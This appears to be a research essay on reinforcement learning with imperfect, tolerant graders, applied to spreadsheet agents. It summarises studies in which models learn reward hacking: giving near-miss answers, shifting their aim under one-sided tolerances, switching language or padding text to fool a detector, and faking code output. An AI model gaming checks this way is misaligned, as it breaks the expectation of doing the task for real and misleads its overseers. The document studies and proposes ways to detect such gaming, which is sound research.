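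For ratios such as profit margins, the system recalculates the value from the filing and allows a difference of "±0.5%" for rounding. Guo and colleagues don't specify whether this means 0.5% of the value or 0.5 percentage points. For the sample workbook's growth rate of 5.37%, a tolerance of 0.5% of the value is about 0.027 percentage points, which would reject a harmless rounding to 5.4%, while a tolerance of 0.5 percentage points would accept the incorrect value 5.12%.

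## Training a model against a tolerant grader

A grader's tolerance affects which answers a model learns to give during training, because reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more likely. If the grader accepts near misses, the model can learn to produce them. Regrading finished answers at a different tolerance changes only their scores.

### How a near miss earns a reward

When training compares several attempts at one question, an attempt gets a positive weight if it scores above the group's average and a negative one if it scores below.

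Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on sums of decimals such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which equals 79.637. Suppose a model makes these four attempts at that sum:

| Answer | Relative error | Weight with an exact grader | Weight with a 10% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79.637 | 0 | +1.7 | +0.6 |
| 80.637 | 1.3% | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| 76.637 | 3.8% | −0.6 | +0.6 |
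| 179.637 | 126% | −0.6 | −1.7 |

Training with the exact grader reinforces only the right answer, while training with the tolerant grader reinforces two wrong answers as strongly as the right one and discourages only the wild error. Once the model stops making errors that large, all four attempts pass and their weights are zero, so the model learns nothing more from the question, even if three of its answers are still wrong.

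### The experiment with sums of decimals

Egashira and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, to add three to six numbers without a calculator. Both models started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% when trained with an exact grader. Training ran for 500 steps, each with four attempts at each of 64 questions. The researchers also checked every attempt exactly to track the models' true accuracy.

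One tolerant grader accepted any answer with a relative error below 0.1, and another accepted any answer with a relative error below 1. If the correct answer is 79.637, the first accepts answers from about 71.7 to 87.6, and the second accepts anything between 0 and 159.274.

By about step 50, the false-pass rate had risen to nearly 1, so almost every attempt earned a reward. True accuracy improved at first and then levelled off. On 500 new questions, the models were correct this often:

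| Grader used in training | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Exact | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts relative errors below 0.1 | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts relative errors below 1 | 66.9% | 50.8% |
| Accepts wrong answers at random, half the time | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers at random, half the time | 84.1% | 80.0% |

Narrowing the tolerance tenfold gained only two to four percentage points. Accepting half of all wrong answers at random did much less damage than either tolerance.

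Training with the tolerant graders may also have taught Qwen less arithmetic than its rise to 69.2% suggests. Language models choose their words partly at random, and reducing that randomness raised the untrained Qwen model from 20.6% to 53.3%. Training may also have made Qwen's word choices less random. Reducing randomness raised the untrained OLMo model only to 28.3%.

The plateau also appeared with different random seeds, two other training algorithms and a larger model, OLMo3-32B. With one of those algorithms, accuracy began to fall slightly after about step 200, as the model gave more answers that were close but wrong.

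### A tolerance of 0.0001

Tolerances of 10% and 100% are far wider than those of most spreadsheet graders. But Egashira and colleagues also tried narrower ones, down to 0.0001, on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions. Its accuracy levelled off at 0.0001 but eventually fell at every wider tolerance they tried.

They suggest that this model could already produce nearly correct answers, so rewarding such answers did little to improve it. That explains why accuracy would stop rising, but not why it would fall.

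Even a relative tolerance of 0.0001 accepts inexact answers on this task. When the correct sum is 1,043.9201, the tolerance is about 0.104, so an answer of 1,044 passes. Xin found that for whole numbers, the same tolerance accepts an answer that is off by one once the correct answer reaches 10,000. A narrow tolerance may therefore hold back a capable model more than a weak one, since most of the capable model's answers already fall within it. The evidence for this comes from a single small model.

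### When the tolerance is on one side

Egashira and colleagues next halved the accepted interval and placed it entirely above or entirely below the correct answer. This grader accepted fewer wrong answers at the start of training but gave worse results than the symmetric one, especially for OLMo. The false-pass rate again rose to nearly 1.

The reason is probably that the range of accepted answers determines where it is safest to aim. Suppose a model's answers scatter evenly around a target. If the grader accepts errors of up to 10% in either direction, the model passes most often by aiming at the correct answer, but if the grader accepts only answers from 0% to 10% too high, the model does best by aiming 5% too high. Egashira and colleagues similarly suggest that the one-sided interval pushes the model towards overestimating or underestimating.

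Someone who compared the two graders' error rates before training would have chosen the one-sided grader, which turned out worse.

A slightly asymmetric tolerance, such as one that allows a cent below the value per share and half a cent above it, shifts the safest target by only a quarter of a cent. An open-ended limit is riskier. One *scBench* task accepts any answer of about 47% or less, and a model trained on such tasks could earn full reward by always giving a very low number.

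### False failures mostly delay learning

Other graders in the same study rejected some correct answers. One failed any correct answer that contained a common piece of mathematical formatting. The models first learned to avoid the formatting, then improved at arithmetic. Qwen finished at 85.2% and OLMo at 93.0%, both almost level with exact grading. Under the opposite rule, which failed correct answers without that formatting, Qwen finished at 85.1% but OLMo at 84.6%, about nine points below exact grading. Rejecting correct answers therefore does not always just delay learning, at least within 500 steps.

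An extreme version failed every correct answer written in English, so at first almost no attempt earned a reward. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive English words that caused the language-detection program to misclassify its answers. Both models then improved at arithmetic, but later than with the milder rules.

The models could avoid these false failures because the failures depended on how the answer was written. The same may be true of some false failures in spreadsheets. For example, a purely relative tolerance fails a balance check that contains 0.00000000745 instead of 0, and a model might learn to put ROUND around the formula, which is a good habit anyway.

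A model can't avoid a false failure caused by a wrong reference workbook. Every correct attempt scores 0, and an attempt that happens to repeat the reference's mistake gets the positive weight.

### Why tolerance errors aren't random

Egashira and colleagues call a grader's errors random if the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is right. Errors are systematic if the chance also depends on something else about the question or the answer, such as how far the answer is from the expected value.

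Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out a theory of training with random errors. A correct attempt passes with a probability of 1 minus the false-failure rate, and a wrong attempt passes with a probability equal to the false-pass rate. The difference between these probabilities is:

J = 1 − false-pass rate − false-failure rate

On average, the weight of a correct attempt exceeds that of a wrong one by J divided by the spread of the scores. When J is above zero, training favours correct answers, and the theory predicts that it reaches the same final accuracy as with a perfect grader, but more slowly. When J is zero the model learns nothing, and when J is negative it gets worse. Rad and colleagues flipped verdicts at random on programming tasks and found, as predicted, that training improved the model when J was positive and made it worse when J was negative.

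Real training runs stop before a model that learns slowly has caught up. Gupta and Joshi report that at a J of 0.3, the models scored 16.0 when most grading errors were false failures and 14.6 when most were false passes, compared with 20.8 when the verdicts were correct.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive the same factor for the size of the learning signal under two assumptions. The first is that the grader's error rates don't vary with the question or the answer. The second is that, given whether an answer is right, the grader's errors are independent of the randomness in how the model produced it.

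A tolerance breaks these assumptions because whether a wrong answer passes depends on the size of its error. A model can learn to make errors small enough to pass, whereas it couldn't influence a grader that passed wrong answers at random.

In the invented test with 600 right and 400 wrong answers, a tolerance of 5% gives a false-pass rate of 21% and a false-failure rate of zero, so J is 0.79. If the grader's errors were random, training would only be somewhat slower. But training discourages only the 316 wrong answers that are more than 5% off. If the model replaced all of them with errors of 1% to 5%, the false-pass rate would be 100% and J would be zero, with no more correct answers than before. Something similar had happened with the sums of decimals by step 50.

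J doesn't explain why the instruction-trained model got worse at the wider tolerances. A tolerance that accepts all correct answers has no false failures, so J can't fall below zero, and the theory predicts that the model will at worst stay the same.

### When an imperfect grader is good enough

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short programming problems. They reversed every test result in a random share of the groups of attempts. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the average score stayed within one percentage point of the score from training with correct results. At 30%, it was about two points lower. The uncertainty is wide enough that the true losses could be larger.

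These reversals were random and changed each time a problem came up, so a model had nothing consistent to exploit. Plesner and colleagues write that their results don't establish robustness to persistent biases. In another run, a small language model judged the programs, and the rewards it gave kept rising while the trained model's true score peaked at 0.704 and then fell. The best score from training with real tests was 0.900.

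Some persistent errors do little harm, though. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes training a model on 250 programming tasks with tests that let some wrong programs through. The tests had the same weaknesses throughout, but the reward going to wrong programs stayed flat and the model still improved.

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their 58 studies that the kind of grading error matters more than how often it occurs, and that the worst false passes are those a model can learn to trigger. A gap in one program's tests usually lets through only a particular bug in that program. A tolerant grader accepts a roughly correct number on every sum, which probably makes approximating much easier to learn.

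### An exact grader every tenth step

Egashira and colleagues also tried alternating between a tolerant grader and an exact one. Using the exact grader on only one step in ten mostly replaced the plateau with a delay. On the other nine steps, nearly every attempt passes and the weights are close to zero, so the model learns mostly from the exact steps.

This didn't stop the false passes. On the tolerant steps, the false-pass rate still rose to nearly 1 in most cases.

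When Qwen was trained only with a grader that accepted any answer containing the word "python", it learned to write something that looked like code and make up the code's output, and it finished with an accuracy of 0.6%. Using an exact grader every tenth step only slowed this collapse, but using one every second step prevented it.

Alternating between exact and tolerant grading makes sense when exact grading takes a lot of computation. For a cell with a known expected value, a tolerance of 10^−9 takes no more computation than one of 1%, so a designer can use the narrow one at every step. Exact grading takes more computation when a task allows rounded inputs. For these tasks, the grader could recalculate the reference workbook with the agent's own inputs on one step in ten and use a wider tolerance on the rest.

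### Giving closer answers more reward

A very narrow tolerance can stall training too, because if every attempt fails, all the weights are zero again. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *MedCalc-R1*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on medical calculations with five absolute tolerances:

| Tolerance in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 22.45% |
| 0.01 | 26.27% |
| 0.1 | 24.68% |
| 1 | 25.00% |
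| 10 | 23.25% |

The middle tolerances did slightly better than the extremes, but the differences are small and the table has no margins of error. A fixed tolerance is also looser for small answers than for large ones. One problem has an answer of about 10.02, so a tolerance of 10 accepts anything from 0.02 to 20.02. The benchmark accepts answers up to 5% off on that problem, so you can't tell from its accuracy score whether a narrower tolerance made the model more precise.

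A graded reward did much better, at 37.90%. It gives 2 points for an answer within 1 of the expected value e and −3 for any other answer x, then adds:

exp(−|x − e|)

An exact answer earns 3 points, one that is off by 0.5 earns 2.61, and one that is off by 2 gets −2.86. Even when every attempt in a group is within the tolerance, the closer ones earn more, so there is still a training signal for improving the model.

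*SLIC* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for circuit design. A design passes if it comes within 5% of four targets. Passing designs earn between 1 and 1.5 points, depending on their margin beyond the targets, so a group in which every design passes can still produce a learning signal. The bonus also encourages the model to do better than just pass.

Another option is to narrow the tolerance as the model improves, because a strict tolerance would give almost no reward early on and a loose one would stop rewarding improvement later. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), a study of models that analyse images of tumour tissue, does this in three stages for questions about counts. For a count of 20, the tolerance goes from 20 to 10 and then to 6. The final tolerance is still very wide for a spreadsheet.

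### What this means for spreadsheet agents

Chi and colleagues trained a model on spreadsheets, using the rule that rounds both numbers to two decimals. Over 60 steps, the average reward rose from about 0.21 to 0.33, and accuracy on SpreadsheetBench rose from 19.3% to 23.4%. They used the same rule in training and in the final test, so both would have accepted a wrong growth rate of 0.0512 if the correct value also rounded to 0.05. About two-thirds of attempts still failed at the end of training.

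Chi and colleagues didn't compare different tolerances, and nobody else appears to have done so for spreadsheet training. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of grader errors on tasks where an agent uses tools over many steps.

The results for sums may not carry over directly. A model that adds decimals without a calculator makes slips, many of them close to the right answer. A spreadsheet agent can leave the arithmetic to Excel, so its near misses are more likely to come from a choice, such as leaving out a small item or using a simpler formula. A model can repeat such a choice on every task. For example, calculating an investment's real return by subtracting inflation from its nominal return passes a 5% tolerance whenever inflation is 5% or less. Requiring every cell to match makes such shortcuts harder to exploit, because the error has to stay within the tolerance in every cell it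 affects.

With little extra work, a training team can check whether a model is learning to exploit the tolerance by saving some of the rewarded workbooks at each stage and grading them again with a much narrower tolerance. If a growing share of them fail the second check, the model may be exploiting the tolerance, and someone should look at the formulas in those workbooks.
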